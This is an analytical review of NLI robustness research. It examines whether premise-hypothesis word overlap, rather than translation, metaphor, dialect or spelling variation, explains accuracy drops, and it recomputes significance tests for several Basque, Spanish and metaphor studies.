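The paper's error analysis covers pairs that models got right in English and wrong in Dutch, and counts those with high overlap, meaning at most four words that differ. Among entailed pairs that the Dutch models labelled neutral, the share with high overlap fell from 62–66% in English to 41–47% in Dutch. It fell from 40% to 28% in the test set as a whole, and only from 42–44% to 38% among neutral pairs that the models labelled as entailed. (This reading assumes that the arrows in the error table point from the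 predicted label to the correct one, which fits the paper's confusion matrices.) So the missed entailments lost more overlap than average, as an overlap bias would predict. But entailed pairs have more overlap to lose, and the analysis does not include how much the correctly labelled ones lost.

*XNLIeu* measured how overlap varies with the label. In its Basque translation of XNLI, entailed pairs have the highest overlap, as in English. In a small test set that Basque speakers wrote from scratch, contradictions have about as much overlap as entailments. Fine-tuned models scored roughly 10 points lower on this native set. The best model's F1 score on entailment fell from 83 to 71.2, making entailment its weakest label. Such a drop could happen even if average overlap stayed the same, because overlap no longer separates entailments from contradictions. The native set also has fewer negation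 clues and more references to Basque culture, so overlap can't explain the whole 10-point drop.

### Translating the two sentences together

If translating the premise and hypothesis separately causes the problem, translating them together should reduce it. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*. They adapted two versions of a translation system to the style of the training data. One translated each sentence separately, and the other translated the premise and hypothesis together. RoBERTa trained on original English reached 80.8% accuracy on XNLI with separate translation and 83.8% with joint translation.

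The 3-point gain is what the overlap explanation predicts, but context also improves translations in other ways, such as by clarifying what a pronoun refers to. Translating the parts of an item together also added 3.4 points on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, and 2.9 on XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, though shared words are presumably a much poorer clue in those tasks. In the same paper, training on back-translated text also improved accuracy on MARC, from 57.6% to 58.8%. MARC asks for the star rating of a product review, so an item has no second sentence to overlap with, and its test reviews were not translated from English.

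The 2020 study has a similar comparison in question answering. The translators of the XQuAD and MLQA datasets could see the relevant passage when they translated a question. When models were tested directly on these human translations, training on translated data brought no clear improvement. When a machine translated MLQA's passages and questions separately into English, training on back-translated data raised RoBERTa's average F1 from 61.8 to 62.4. The gain is small but in the direction one would expect if inconsistent wording were lowering scores.

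Translation affects recent LLMs as well, though not always in ways that overlap would explain. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* fine-tuned six LLMs on a Hebrew translation of MNLI and tested them on items built from native Hebrew text. The three strongest lost 0.26 to 0.29 in macro-F1 (the average F1 score over the three labels). Most of the loss came from neutral items. The models labelled 59% to 75% of these as contradictions, compared with 2% or 3% before. A model that had started to answer "entailment" too often or too rarely would make different mistakes. The neutral hypotheses in that dataset come from other documents but resemble their premises in topic, and the models may have learned a different boundary between neutral and contradiction.

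### Rewriting metaphors

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri wanted to know whether metaphors make inference harder for LLMs. They collected English items with metaphors from five datasets:

- **Figurative-NLI** changes a single verb. "The company released him after many years of service" entails that it fired him, but not that it hired him.
- **IMPLI** has annotators replace the metaphor with literal wording for an entailed hypothesis, or change the meaning while keeping most of the words for a non-entailed one.
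- **FLUTE** uses sentences that GPT-3 drafted and people edited.
- **Fig-QA** contrasts two endings, so that a girl has "the flightiness of a sparrow" or "the flightiness of a rock", and is therefore fickle or stable.
- **Meta4XNLI** selects items with metaphors from XNLI and from the Spanish-original test set of 2020, whose authors wrote new sentences instead of replacing words.

The LLM Command R+ then replaced every sentence that contained a metaphor with a literal paraphrase. The other sentences and all the labels stayed the same. In a dataset such as IMPLI, a premise and hypothesis that had differed by one phrase could now differ almost everywhere. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best of seven LLMs on average. Each cell shows the value for the original items, then for the paraphrased ones. Distance is the average number of character edits between premise and hypothesis,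 and length is the average number of tokens in a sentence.

| Dataset | Items | Distance | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta4XNLI | 598 | 101.44 → 108.42 | 16.02 → 16.73 | 90.47 → 88.63 |
| Fig-QA | 2,188 | 27.31 → 36.32 | 7.00 → 7.58 | 85.24 → 80.57 |
| Figurative-NLI | 613 | 6.07 → 24.22 | 7.33 → 8.10 | 95.43 → 88.58 |
| FLUTE | 248 | 23.60 → 37.20 | 8.74 → 9.93 | 87.50 → 86.69 |
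| IMPLI | 668 | 12.37 → 35.21 | 9.10 → 9.66 | 95.04 → 87.57 |

In all five datasets, distance rose and accuracy fell. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence LLMs more than metaphors do.

Not all of these drops in accuracy are statistically reliable. The researchers report how many items changed from right to wrong, and the number that changed from wrong to right can be calculated from the accuracies. These two counts are enough to run McNemar's test.

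| Dataset | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta4XNLI | 35 | 24 | 2.1 |
| Fig-QA | 193 | 91 | 36.6 |
| Figurative-NLI | 57 | 15 | 24.5 |
| FLUTE | 13 | 11 | 0.2 |
| IMPLI | 77 | 27 | 24.0 |

The test statistics for the drops in accuracy on Fig-QA, Figurative-NLI and IMPLI are far above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. The statistics for Meta4XNLI and FLUTE are below it, and the drop on FLUTE is a net loss of two items.

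### Does distance explain the falls?

Across four of the five datasets, accuracy on the original items falls as edit distance rises from 6 to 27 characters. Meta4XNLI is the exception, since its distance is almost four times Fig-QA's but its accuracy is 5 points higher. Its sentences are about twice as long, which inflates the distance. The datasets also differ in topic, difficulty and how people wrote them, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of overlap even if all five followed the same pattern.

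Comparing each dataset with its own paraphrases is better, because each paraphrase corresponds to an original item. The rise in edit distance and the drop in accuracy correlate at 0.72, but with only five datasets the correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. FLUTE fits the pattern worst, with edit distance rising 13.6 characters and accuracy dropping 0.8 points.

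Sentence length may explain why. If one sentence in each FLUTE pair accounts for all the added length, it gained about 2.4 tokens. At roughly six characters per token, counting the space, that is about 14 characters, enough to account for the whole rise in edit distance. By the same estimate, added length accounts for the whole rise for Meta4XNLI and most of it for Fig-QA, but only half for Figurative-NLI and less than a third for IMPLI. The two datasets with the most rewording left after subtracting added length also lost the most accuracy. This rough calculation supports the overlap explanation more than the raw distances do.

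But heavier rewriting is more likely to change the meaning. In one Meta4XNLI pair labelled as entailment, the premise was that a woman was Chanel's muse for seven years, and the hypothesis was that she was Chanel's muse. Command R+ changed the premise to say that she worked as a model for Chanel. The hypothesis no longer follows, as Qwen correctly predicted, but its answer was counted as an error because the old label was kept. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri list such label shifts as one of three causes of error, along with paraphrases that still contain metaphors and lower overlap. They don't say how many errors each one caused, so wrong labels could explain part of the drops in accuracy on IMPLI and Figurative-NLI.

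The quality of the paraphrases affects accuracy. The two LLMs tested on both versions scored about 3 points lower on average when Mistral 7B, rather than Command R+, wrote the paraphrases.

Some of the errors are also the opposite of what an overlap bias would produce. In one non-entailed IMPLI pair, the premise was originally "And they felt it rising, rising" and the hypothesis "And they felt the carpet rising, rising". When the premise was paraphrased as "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height", Qwen switched from non-entailment to entailment. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this error and a similar one in FLUTE to the lower overlap, but with less overlap, an overlap bias would have pushed Qwen towards non-entailment.

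High overlap could instead help the model by making the sentences in a pair easier to compare. When they differ only in "it" and "the carpet", the model has one difference to judge, whatever the label. A full paraphrase adds many other differences, which make that one harder to find. This would still be an effect of overlap, but paraphrasing would then lower accuracy on both labels, which an overlap bias would not do. Separate results for each label would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study does not report them.

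Results for the other LLMs are harder to reconcile with either version. On Fig-QA, the three largest models did worse on the paraphrases, but the four with 8 billion parameters or fewer all did better, by 1.5 to 7.3 points. The sentences, and therefore the increase in distance, were the same for all seven models. The smaller ones probably had trouble with the metaphors themselves, and literal wording helped them more than any loss of overlap hurt them. On this dataset, at least, metaphor seems to matter more for small models than Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's conclusion suggests.

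### Which case comes nearer to showing cause?

The translation study comes closer to answering this question than the metaphor study, because Artetxe and colleagues changed the training data and kept the test items fixed. Every model was tested on the same items, so their labels, meaning and difficulty can't explain why one model did better than another. The gains disappeared on the untranslated Spanish and English items, which served as a control. In the metaphor study, rewriting the test items changed their wording, length and figurative language at once, and sometimes the correct answer, with no control for any of these changes.

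The translation study shows that models trained on original text lose accuracy on translated text partly because the two kinds of text differ. Overlap is a good candidate for the difference that matters, because the models predicted entailment too rarely and did better when the sentences were translated together. But back-translation also changed how the models handled opposites, numbers and negation. The metaphor study did measure a change in edit distance, but it could not separate the effect of that change from the effects of others.

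A researcher could test this directly with existing data, because XNLI has the same items in English and 14 translations. They could calculate containment for each item in each language, then apply the decomposition by overlap and label. If overlap is responsible, the entailments that XLM-R misses only in translation should mostly be those that lost shared words.

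## Did edit distance explain the drop on Basque and Spanish dialects?

In the metaphor study, edit distance rose as accuracy fell. In a 2025 study of Basque and Spanish dialects by Bengoetxea and colleagues, models were less accurate after speakers rewrote standard sentences in their own dialects, but the average edit distance between premise and hypothesis stayed about the same. The researchers concluded that overlap did not cause the drop and that the dialects themselves probably did. They also measured the distance from each dialect sentence to its standard original. Greater distances went with lower accuracy in some dialects and higher accuracy in others.

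### How speakers rewrote the items

Bengoetxea and colleagues started from the native Basque test set in *XNLIeu*, which has 621 items. Its premises are 207 sentences from recent Basque news, and Basque speakers wrote one hypothesis per label for each. The researchers then asked 12 native speakers to rewrite about 20 short sentences each, as they would say them in their own dialect. The speakers could change words, grammar and spelling. One of them turned "Zeharo hunkituta gelditu nintzen ezusteko agur honekin", about being moved by an unexpected farewell, into "Asko emoziona nintzen ezusteko agur horregaz", which keeps only three of the original seven words.

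The new dataset, XNLIvar, has 894 Basque items, because four speakers rewrote the same ten sentences and one speaker also supplied "allocutive" versions, in which the verb marks whether the listener is a man or a woman. Of these items, 591 are in the Central dialect, 240 in the Western and 63 in the Navarrese. (The paper gives 592 for Central, which is one too many for the total.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the 621 Basque items into Spanish, and the researchers reviewed the translations by hand. Two speakers from Cuba and one each from Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife then rewrote them, producing 666 items. Some speakers found it hard to add any dialect features because the varieties of Spanish have so much in common.

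The instructions were to use more informal language as well as dialect features, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from colloquial wording. The researchers also don't report whether they checked that the labels still held after the rewriting, or how well people do on the dialect items.

### How far accuracy fell

Bengoetxea and colleagues tested two multilingual encoders, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, fine-tuned on English or translated MNLI. They also tried translating the test items into English. Each cell below gives accuracy on the standard items, then on the dialect items.

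| Language and encoder | English training data | Translated training data | Test items translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, XLM-R | 72.09 → 68.24 | 75.63 → 73.21 | 75.85 → 71.63 |
| Basque, mDeBERTa | 70.21 → 67.26 | 72.14 → 69.77 | 72.68 → 70.28 |
| Spanish, XLM-R | 74.02 → 73.07 | 74.61 → 73.72 | 73.86 → 71.77 |
| Spanish, mDeBERTa | 74.13 → 71.57 | 72.25 → 70.77 | 72.30 → 69.89 |

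Accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.0 points in Basque and 1.7 in Spanish. The drop was less than 1 point in only two of the six Spanish comparisons, although the paper says this was true in most cases. Two encoders pre-trained only on Basque also lost accuracy. RoBERTa-Euscrawl fell from 73.43% to 72.24%, and BERTeus from 68.81% to 63.67%.

The researchers also tested two LLMs, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, with five prompts. With its best prompt for Basque, which phrased the task as a question and included three solved examples, Gemma's accuracy fell from 68.28% to 61.52%. Across the five prompts, Gemma lost between 5.7 and 8.9 points on Basque, and Llama lost between 5.0 and 11.5. Most of the Spanish drops were under 2.5 points, although Llama lost 7.9 with one prompt.

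Smaller LLMs gave less consistent results. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did better on dialect Basque than on standard Basque with three of the five prompts. But it scored below chance on the standard items with three of the prompts, so these differences mean little.

The dialect sets contain several versions of some sentences, so those sentences count more than others in these comparisons. Bengoetxea and colleagues therefore removed the repeats, leaving 621 dialect items that match the standard ones one to one. The table shows the best encoder and the best LLM for each language.

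| Language and model | Standard | All dialect items | Parallel dialect items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, XLM-R | 75.63 | 73.21 | 71.77 |
| Basque, Gemma 2 27B | 68.28 | 61.52 | 60.39 |
| Spanish, XLM-R | 74.61 | 73.72 | 73.00 |
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 70B | 77.29 | 75.52 | 77.13 |

On the parallel items, the Basque drops grow to 3.9 points for XLM-R and 7.9 for Gemma. XLM-R's drop had looked smaller with the 273 extra versions included because it labelled about 76% of them correctly. XLM-R kept 91% of its above-chance accuracy, and Gemma kept 77%. Llama's drop on Spanish shrinks to a single answer, from 480 correct to 479.

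### Are the drops statistically reliable?

Bengoetxea and colleagues report that the differences on the parallel items are significant for both kinds of model in both languages (p < .001, chi-square test of independence). This cannot be right for Llama, because no test of accuracy would give such a low p-value for a difference of one item in 621.

The paper's other p-values also look too low. The p-values below are new calculations from its published accuracies, using an ordinary chi-square test that treats the standard and dialect items as two separate samples.

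| Language and model | Net loss in items | p |
|---|---|---|
| Basque, XLM-R | 24 | .12 |
| Basque, Gemma 2 27B | 49 | .004 |
| Spanish, XLM-R | 10 | .52 |
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | .95 |

By this test, only Gemma's drop on Basque is significant, and not at the .001 level. But the test is too conservative here, because each dialect item has a standard counterpart. McNemar's test is better suited to paired items. The paper does not give the counts needed to run it, but the net losses still limit what its result could be.

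Gemma's drop is significant at the 5% level however many answers changed. Even if all 621 had changed, the test statistic would be 3.87, above the threshold of 3.84. If no more than 221 changed, p would be below .001, as the paper reports. XLM-R's drop on Basque is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 150 answers changed, which seems plausible, but p is below .001 only if no more than 52 did. For XLM-R's drop on Spanish, p cannot be below .001, because the lowest possible value is .002, which the exact version of the test gives if exactly ten answers changed, all from right to wrong.

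These limits are approximate for XLM-R. Its accuracies seem to be averages over several training runs, since 75.63% of 621 is not a whole number. *XNLIeu* reports a standard deviation of 1.3 points across three training runs of XLM-R, tested on the same 621 native items. The items are also not fully independent, because each premise has three hypotheses.

The researchers may have got the published p-values by using the wrong table. They may have sorted the 621 items by whether the model was right on the standard version and whether it was right on the dialect version, then run a test of independence. That test shows whether the two sets of answers are related. They almost certainly are, because a hard inference usually stays hard in dialect, so the p-value would be tiny even if accuracy had not changed. This is a guess, but it would explain why p is below .001 in every case, including Llama's.

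Gemma's drop in accuracy on Basque is reliable, and XLM-R's probably is too. For XLM-R and Llama on Spanish, the differences on the parallel items are small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell in every encoder comparison, which makes a real effect on Spanish more likely, but the comparisons all reuse the same sentences, so they are far from independent.

### The distance between premise and hypothesis

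To test whether overlap was responsible, Bengoetxea and colleagues calculated the average number of character edits between premise and hypothesis and plotted it for the standard and dialect sets, next to the encoders' accuracy. In both languages, the distance stayed about level while accuracy fell. They conclude that overlap "appears to have minimal impact". Their research centre, HiTZ, goes further on the dataset's web page, *XNLIvar*, stating that overlap "plays no role".

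This evidence is only two averages per language. The study does not report distance or accuracy by label, so opposite changes in overlap for entailments and other items could have cancelled out in the averages. It also compares the native set with the full dialect set, in which some sentences count several times. The parallel set would have made a cleaner comparison.

The paper also does not specify which sentences the speakers rewrote. If they rewrote both the premise and the hypothesis in the same way, the shared words would mostly still match, so the edit distance between the two sentences could hardly have changed, whatever happened to accuracy. Overlap would then be an unlikely cause of the drop, but mainly because of how the researchers built the dataset, and measuring edit distance would add little evidence.

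The speakers seem to have rewritten only the premises. There are 207 premises, and four speakers rewrote the same ten sentences, which adds 30 versions. The total of 237 is just under 20 for each of the 12 speakers, which matches the paper's figure of about 20 sentences each. If they had also rewritten the hypotheses, each speaker would have had nearly 80 sentences. The Spanish figures fit the same reading, since speakers received 50 sentences each and the accuracies for Ecuador imply 150 items, or three per sentence. However, the researchers may have used "sentence" loosely to mean a premise together with its three hypotheses.

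If only the premises changed, many of the words they shared with the hypotheses may have stopped matching, and character distance is a poor way to detect this. In one of the paper's Spanish examples, the standard sentence is "Me quedé completamente conmovido con esta despedida inesperada", and the dialect version is "Me quedé completamente conmovío con ehta dehpedía inehperá". Suppose the hypothesis is "Me quedé conmovido con esta despedida", an invented sentence that leaves out "completely" and "unexpected". All six of its words appear in the standard sentence, but only three appear in the dialect version, even though the other three differ by only one to three characters each.

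| Version | Containment | Character distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences standard | 1 | 25 |
| Only the premise in dialect | 0.5 | 28 |
| Both sentences in dialect | 1 | 23 |

When only the premise changes to dialect, half of the hypothesis's words no longer appear in the premise, but the edit distance rises by just three characters. Most of the distance comes from premise words that the hypothesis leaves out, and respelling the others adds little. A figure that averages hundreds of such pairs could look almost flat even if word overlap had fallen a lot. When both sentences change, the distance drops slightly because the dialect spellings are shorter.

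The nearly unchanged character distance therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's: on average, the rewriting did not make premises and hypotheses much more different in spelling and length. Containment, a different measure, would show whether they still shared as many words.

### The distance between dialect and standard

The study's other distance measure compares each dialect sentence with its standard original. Basque sentences changed more than Spanish ones on average, and Basque accuracy also fell more. Within Basque, Western sentences changed the most, followed by Central and then Navarrese. Dialect research also places Western Basque further from the standard than Central Basque.

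XLM-R's accuracy only partly follows this order. With translated training data, it scored 73.75% on Western and 74.45% on Central, which fits the idea that dialects further from the standard are harder. But the gap is 0.7 points, and with 240 Western and 591 Central items, chance could easily produce a gap of 3 points. With English training data, the order reverses, with 71.25% on Western and 67.17% on Central. mDeBERTa's results are stronger evidence that Western is harder. It scored 66.25% on Western and 72.59% on Central with translated training data, and 62.08% and 70.90% with English.

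Navarrese doesn't fit the pattern, because its sentences are closest to the standard but XLM-R scored only 71.43% on them. The researchers suggest this is because Navarrese makes up just 7% of the data. It has only 63 items, so two more correct answers would have put it above Central. Only one speaker came from Navarre, so the result may also reflect one person's way of writing.

Bengoetxea and colleagues made one comparison between dialects using the same sentences. Two Western and two Central speakers each rewrote the same ten sentences, which gave 60 items per dialect. XLM-R scored 73.14% on the dataset without these Western items and 72.70% without the Central ones, so the Western versions seem harder, but the difference is about 4 correct answers out of 60. Gemma did slightly better on the Western items, since its published accuracies imply 43 correct answers on those and 41 on the Central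 ones.

In Spanish, the relationship is reversed. Sentences from Ecuador and Uruguay were furthest from the standard, and XLM-R was most accurate on them. The item counts below, inferred from the published accuracies, add up to 666.

| Variety | Items | XLM-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 150 | 84.67 |
| Uruguay | 39 | 82.05 |
| Cuba | 195 | 79.49 |
| Andalusia | 165 | 70.91 |
| Tenerife | 117 | 61.54 |

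The speakers from Ecuador and Uruguay mostly replaced words and constructions and kept the standard spelling. One of them changed "construcción futura" (future construction) to "nuevos edificios" (new buildings), which takes many edits. The other speakers mostly respelled words to match their pronunciation, such as "fuersa" for "fuerza", which takes few. Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that encoders find a variety hard because of its non-standard spelling.

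That may be true, but each speaker rewrote different sentences, and some sentences are harder than others in any dialect. XLM-R scored 10 points higher on the Ecuadorian items than on the full standard set (74.61%). Rewriting sentences in Ecuadorian Spanish is unlikely to have made them that much easier, so the speaker from Ecuador probably received easier sentences. The speaker from Tenerife may likewise have received harder ones. A fair comparison of the varieties requires the model's accuracy on the standard originals of each speaker's sentences.

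The distance also depends heavily on who rewrites the sentences, so it isn't a stable property of the dialects. In the 2026 catalogue by Bengoetxea and colleagues, one speaker per dialect rewrote the same items. The Central sentences were further from the standard than the Western ones, the reverse of the 2025 result. Navarrese-Lapurdian, a northern dialect, was the furthest, with an average of 29.4 edits.

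Research on other languages doesn't show a consistent pattern either. *Make Every Letter Count* found that LLMs became worse at matching and translating Bavarian and German words as the edit distance between the words increased. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026), a benchmark of Indian dialects, found that the dialects closest to standard Hindi were the hardest for its translation models, especially when the models had to produce the dialect forms. A short distance may cause problems in translation but not in NLI, because a model translating into a dialect has to get small differences right that an NLI model can often ignore.

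### Overlap or linguistic variation?

Overlap and linguistic variation could both explain the drop, although Bengoetxea and colleagues present them as rival explanations. The versions of each parallel item differ only in the rewriting, so the rewriting must have caused any drop that isn't due to chance, but this doesn't explain how it lowered accuracy. If the speakers rewrote only the premises, it may have done so partly by removing words shared with the hypotheses. An unfamiliar verb in the premise might cause errors both because the model can't interpret it and because it no longer matches the verb in the hypothesis.

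Later results with other encoders show that the drop varies a great deal between models. Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (*BERnaT*, 2025) pre-trained Basque encoders of three sizes and tested them on the same native and dialect sets. They trained some on standard text only, and others also on social media posts and historical books, which contain a lot of dialect. Each cell gives accuracy on the native items, then on the dialect ones.

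| Pre-training text | Medium | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.31 → 65.21 | 71.28 → 68.05 | 74.93 → 74.05 |
| Standard and diverse | 66.51 → 62.30 | 67.95 → 64.91 | 72.79 → 72.82 |

The large encoders lost almost no accuracy. All the models saw the same items, so any change in overlap was the same for each. If lost overlap caused the smaller models' drops, the large ones must depend on overlap less or make up for its loss in some other way. The large models' results also suggest that the rewriting didn't make many labels wrong, since wrong labels should have lowered their scores too. However, Azurmendi and colleagues used all 894 dialect items, and the extra versions had made XLM-R's drop look about 1.4 points smaller than it was on the parallel set.

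Pre-training on dialect text did not clearly help. The large encoder trained only on standard text scored slightly higher on each of the three dialects than the one trained on both standard and dialect text, which Azurmendi and colleagues found surprising. They attribute this to the large amount of NLI training data, which may matter more than the pre-training text. Both encoders did best on Central, then Western, then Navarrese. But they were tested on the same sentences as XLM-R, so the shared order could mean that the Central speakers had easier sentences.

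The main result still holds that rewriting Basque items in dialect makes some models less accurate, most clearly Gemma. The edit distances also show no sign of the pattern in the metaphor study, where paraphrasing made the character-level distance between premise and hypothesis much larger. The stronger claim, that overlap had no part in the drop, remains untested.

HiTZ has published the native items, the dialect items and the parallel subsets, so anyone could test this by calculating containment for every pair before and after the rewriting, rerunning XLM-R and checking whether the new errors are mostly entailments that lost shared words. A larger test is possible with the parallel dataset from the 2026 catalogue, which the first author has posted on Hugging Face. It has the same items in three dialects, so differences between sentences could no longer be mistaken for differences between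 dialects. However, each dialect has only one speaker, so that speaker's habits could still be mistaken for features of the dialect.

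## Why can a model fail when overlap has not changed?

Accuracy can fall by any amount while overlap stays the same. For example, replacing every letter in the premise "the judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "the actor paid the judge" with the next letter of the alphabet gives "uif kvehf xbt qbje cz uif bdups" and "uif bdups qbje uif kvehf". Containment is still 1, Jaccard similarity 0.67, word distance 4 and character distance 17.

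The same is true of any pair of sentences and any code that gives each letter its own replacement. These measures depend only on which letters or words match, and two letters match in the coded text exactly when they matched in the original. In the Levenshtein algorithm, c is therefore 0 or 1 in the same places as before, so every cell of the table keeps its value. Someone could code a whole test set in this way without changing the overlap of a single item, and a model that can't read the code could drop to chance. (Coding only the premise would be different, because few words would still match. The speakers in the Basque and Spanish study seem to have rewritten only the premises.)

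A model that used only the overlap of characters or whole words would give the same answers to the coded items, so a fall in accuracy means the model was using something else, such as the meaning of "paid". But it may also have an overlap bias. When the model can't parse the grammar, overlap can influence its answer, as in the earlier example where an unfamiliar verb replaced "paid". If this happened often, the new errors would mostly be false entailments at high overlap and missed entailments at low overlap.

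Dialects and unusual spellings change a text less than putting it in code does, but they can cause the same kind of failure. Researchers have run controlled experiments on training coverage, tokenizers and particular dialect features, though rarely on NLI alone or with overlap held constant. These experiments do not isolate the effects of altered clues in the hypothesis or a change of writers, which are both plausible causes of failure.

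### Coded languages and training coverage

In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the one above. They coded text in ten languages by shuffling each alphabet, replacing vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants, and told LLMs that the results were newly discovered languages. On XNLI and two other tasks, GPT-5.1 was far less accurate on the coded text than on the original, even when the prompt included word meanings, solved examples and grammar notes. It did best when it translated the coded text into English and then answered in English.

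GPT-5.1 could not break the code. Bafna and colleagues asked it to identify the language of 150 coded texts, decipher them and translate them. It consistently identified French, Hindi, Turkish and Telugu texts as English, and its deciphered versions barely resembled the originals. A stronger model, or one given more text, might succeed. The next-letter code in the example above would also be much easier to break than a shuffled alphabet.

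A model that has seen enough coded text can handle it as well as ordinary text. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) pre-trained a BERT model on English and on "Fake-English", which replaces every English character with a different Unicode character so that the two have no characters in common. After fine-tuning on NLI examples in Fake-English, the model scored 78.0% on XNLI in Fake-English and 77.5% in ordinary English. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes a model that can do this without having seen coded text, because its design makes it treat coded text exactly like the original. How much a code lowers accuracy therefore depends on the model and its training, which the edit distance between two sentences cannot measure.

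Pre-training on dialect text did not improve dialect NLI in Basque, although the results above suggest that it should. Azurmendi and colleagues added social media posts and historical books to the pre-training data for their large encoder. This improved the encoder on five of six tasks with non-standard language, all except dialect NLI, and raised its average over the six from 73.13 to 73.77. An encoder pre-trained only on the posts and books scored 63.68% on dialect NLI, compared with 74.05% for the one trained only on standard text.

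That encoder also scored 64.52% on the standard Basque items, so dialect was not its main difficulty. It may have done badly because its training corpus had only about 209 million words, roughly a sixth of the standard corpus. The posts and books may also contain few of the features the speakers used when rewriting the NLI items. Because the corpora differ in both size and content, the comparison does not isolate the effect of covering a dialect.

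### Unfamiliar spellings and broken words

An unfamiliar spelling can change the tokens a model receives even if it barely changes the character distance. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) note in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* that "doing" may be a single token, while "doin" may be split into "do" and "in". The model must then infer the word from pieces that usually mean something else.

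A shared word can also have different tokens in the premise and the hypothesis. *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know* (2022) examined 500 common long words in a large collection of text. It estimated about 13 ways of splitting each word, counting differences in capital letters, preceding spaces and spellings one edit away. Moving a shared word to the start of a sentence can therefore lower token overlap, even if a measure that ignores capitals still counts the word as a match.

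To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Wegmann and colleagues pre-trained BERT models that differed only in how they split text. One comparison varied the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can use. With only 500 tokens, most words break into very short pieces, while a larger vocabulary keeps more words whole. The table shows average scores on four tasks, including MNLI, before and after the researchers added typing errors or English dialect features.

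| Vocabulary size | Original | Typing errors | Dialect features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 78.2 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 79.4 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 |

Typing errors lowered the score of the model with 500 tokens by 6.9 points and that of the model with 32,000 tokens by 13.3 points. The model with the smallest vocabulary did worst on the original text but best on misspelled text, probably because a typing error leaves most of a word's short pieces intact. Dialect features, including grammatical changes such as "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", lowered every model's score by about 2 points. That example adds the word "me" without breaking up any other words. The choice of vocabulary therefore seems to matter a lot for unusual spelling but very little for these dialect features.

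However, the typing errors were random, so they also reduced overlap. In one pair of questions, "ethical" was spelled correctly in the first but became "ehtical" in the second. A tokenizer with short pieces would probably still give the two spellings several tokens in common, while one with long pieces might give them none. The experiment shows that the tokenizer affects the drop in accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from misreading words rather than failing to match them. A dialect spelling used consistently in both sentences would cause only misreading.

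Fitting the tokenizer to more varied text does not seem to help much. Wegmann and colleagues built tokenizers from tweets, Wikipedia and medical abstracts, and models using them scored between 68.3 and 68.9 on text with typing errors. Azurmendi and colleagues' standard Basque tokenizer averaged 1.29 tokens per word on standard text and 1.62 on varied text. A tokenizer trained on both kinds of text averaged 1.45 on the varied text. Yet the base-sized encoder that used this second tokenizer still scored 3.0 points lower on dialect NLI items than on standard ones, compared with 3.2 points lower for the encoder with the standard tokenizer. The two encoders also differed in their pre-training text, but the result is still evidence against the splitting of words into more tokens as the main cause of the drop.

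Unfamiliar spelling can also lower accuracy on tasks with no second sentence to overlap with. Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026), in *Variation is the Norm*, studied Luxembourgish, which schools teach very little and people spell in many ways. They replaced standard spellings with variants recorded by a spell-checking website, choosing common variants more often. This altered 64% to 83% of the words in the datasets they changed.

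After fine-tuning on standard spelling, LuxemBERT, an encoder pre-trained for Luxembourgish, did worse on variant spellings in two single-sentence tasks. Its F1 score fell from 57.97 to 46.48 at identifying what a bank customer wanted, and from 87.52 to 75.73 at labelling parts of speech. Fine-tuning on both spellings reduced the gap on the banking task from 11.5 points to 2.8. The score on standard spelling also rose, to 68.56, probably partly because the combined data had twice as many examples. But the smaller gap suggests that the model had become better at handling the variants.

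These results isolate the effect of spelling but don't explain it, because Lutgen and colleagues did not measure how the tokenizer split the variants. They also don't show how large the effect would be in NLI. The study's one inference task was WNLI, a small dataset with two labels, and LuxemBERT scored about 50 on it with either spelling. That is roughly what guessing would score, so spelling variation had little room to lower the model's accuracy.

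### New words and endings

A dialect can also have words and endings that the model has never learned. Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, created artificial dialects to vary these differences separately. They started from seven languages, six of which had XNLI items, and tested a multilingual LLM called bloomz7b1. The changes were of three kinds:

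- **Sounds and spelling.** A letter became one with a similar sound whenever it occurred between the same two neighbours, so that Spanish "que" became "cue".
- **Endings.** Common word endings changed, as when "construida" became "construica".
- **Words.** Invented words replaced content words such as nouns and verbs, while function words such as "the" or "of" received heavily altered spellings.

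Each change applied to every occurrence of the same word or letter pattern, so words shared by a premise and hypothesis should have stayed shared, much as they do in a letter code, although the researchers did not measure overlap. Accuracy still tended to fall as they made more changes. Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to testing dialect differences with overlap held constant.

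Replacing content words did more damage than altering the same proportion of function words. But real dialects often differ more in their function words. The researchers estimated that five relatives of Hindi, including Bhojpuri and Maithili, had different forms for 67% to 81% of function words but only 14% to 24% of content words. Severity can't be compared directly between words, endings and sounds, because changing half of a language's endings isn't the same as changing half of its words.

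The evidence that new words matter most in NLI comes from a single test on Hindi. The researchers changed half of the word endings and half of the function words, then replaced more and more content words. The total drop in accuracy on XNLI was about as large as the drop from the word changes alone, so the altered endings seemed to add little. On a story-completion task, the total drop was closer to the sum of the separate drops.

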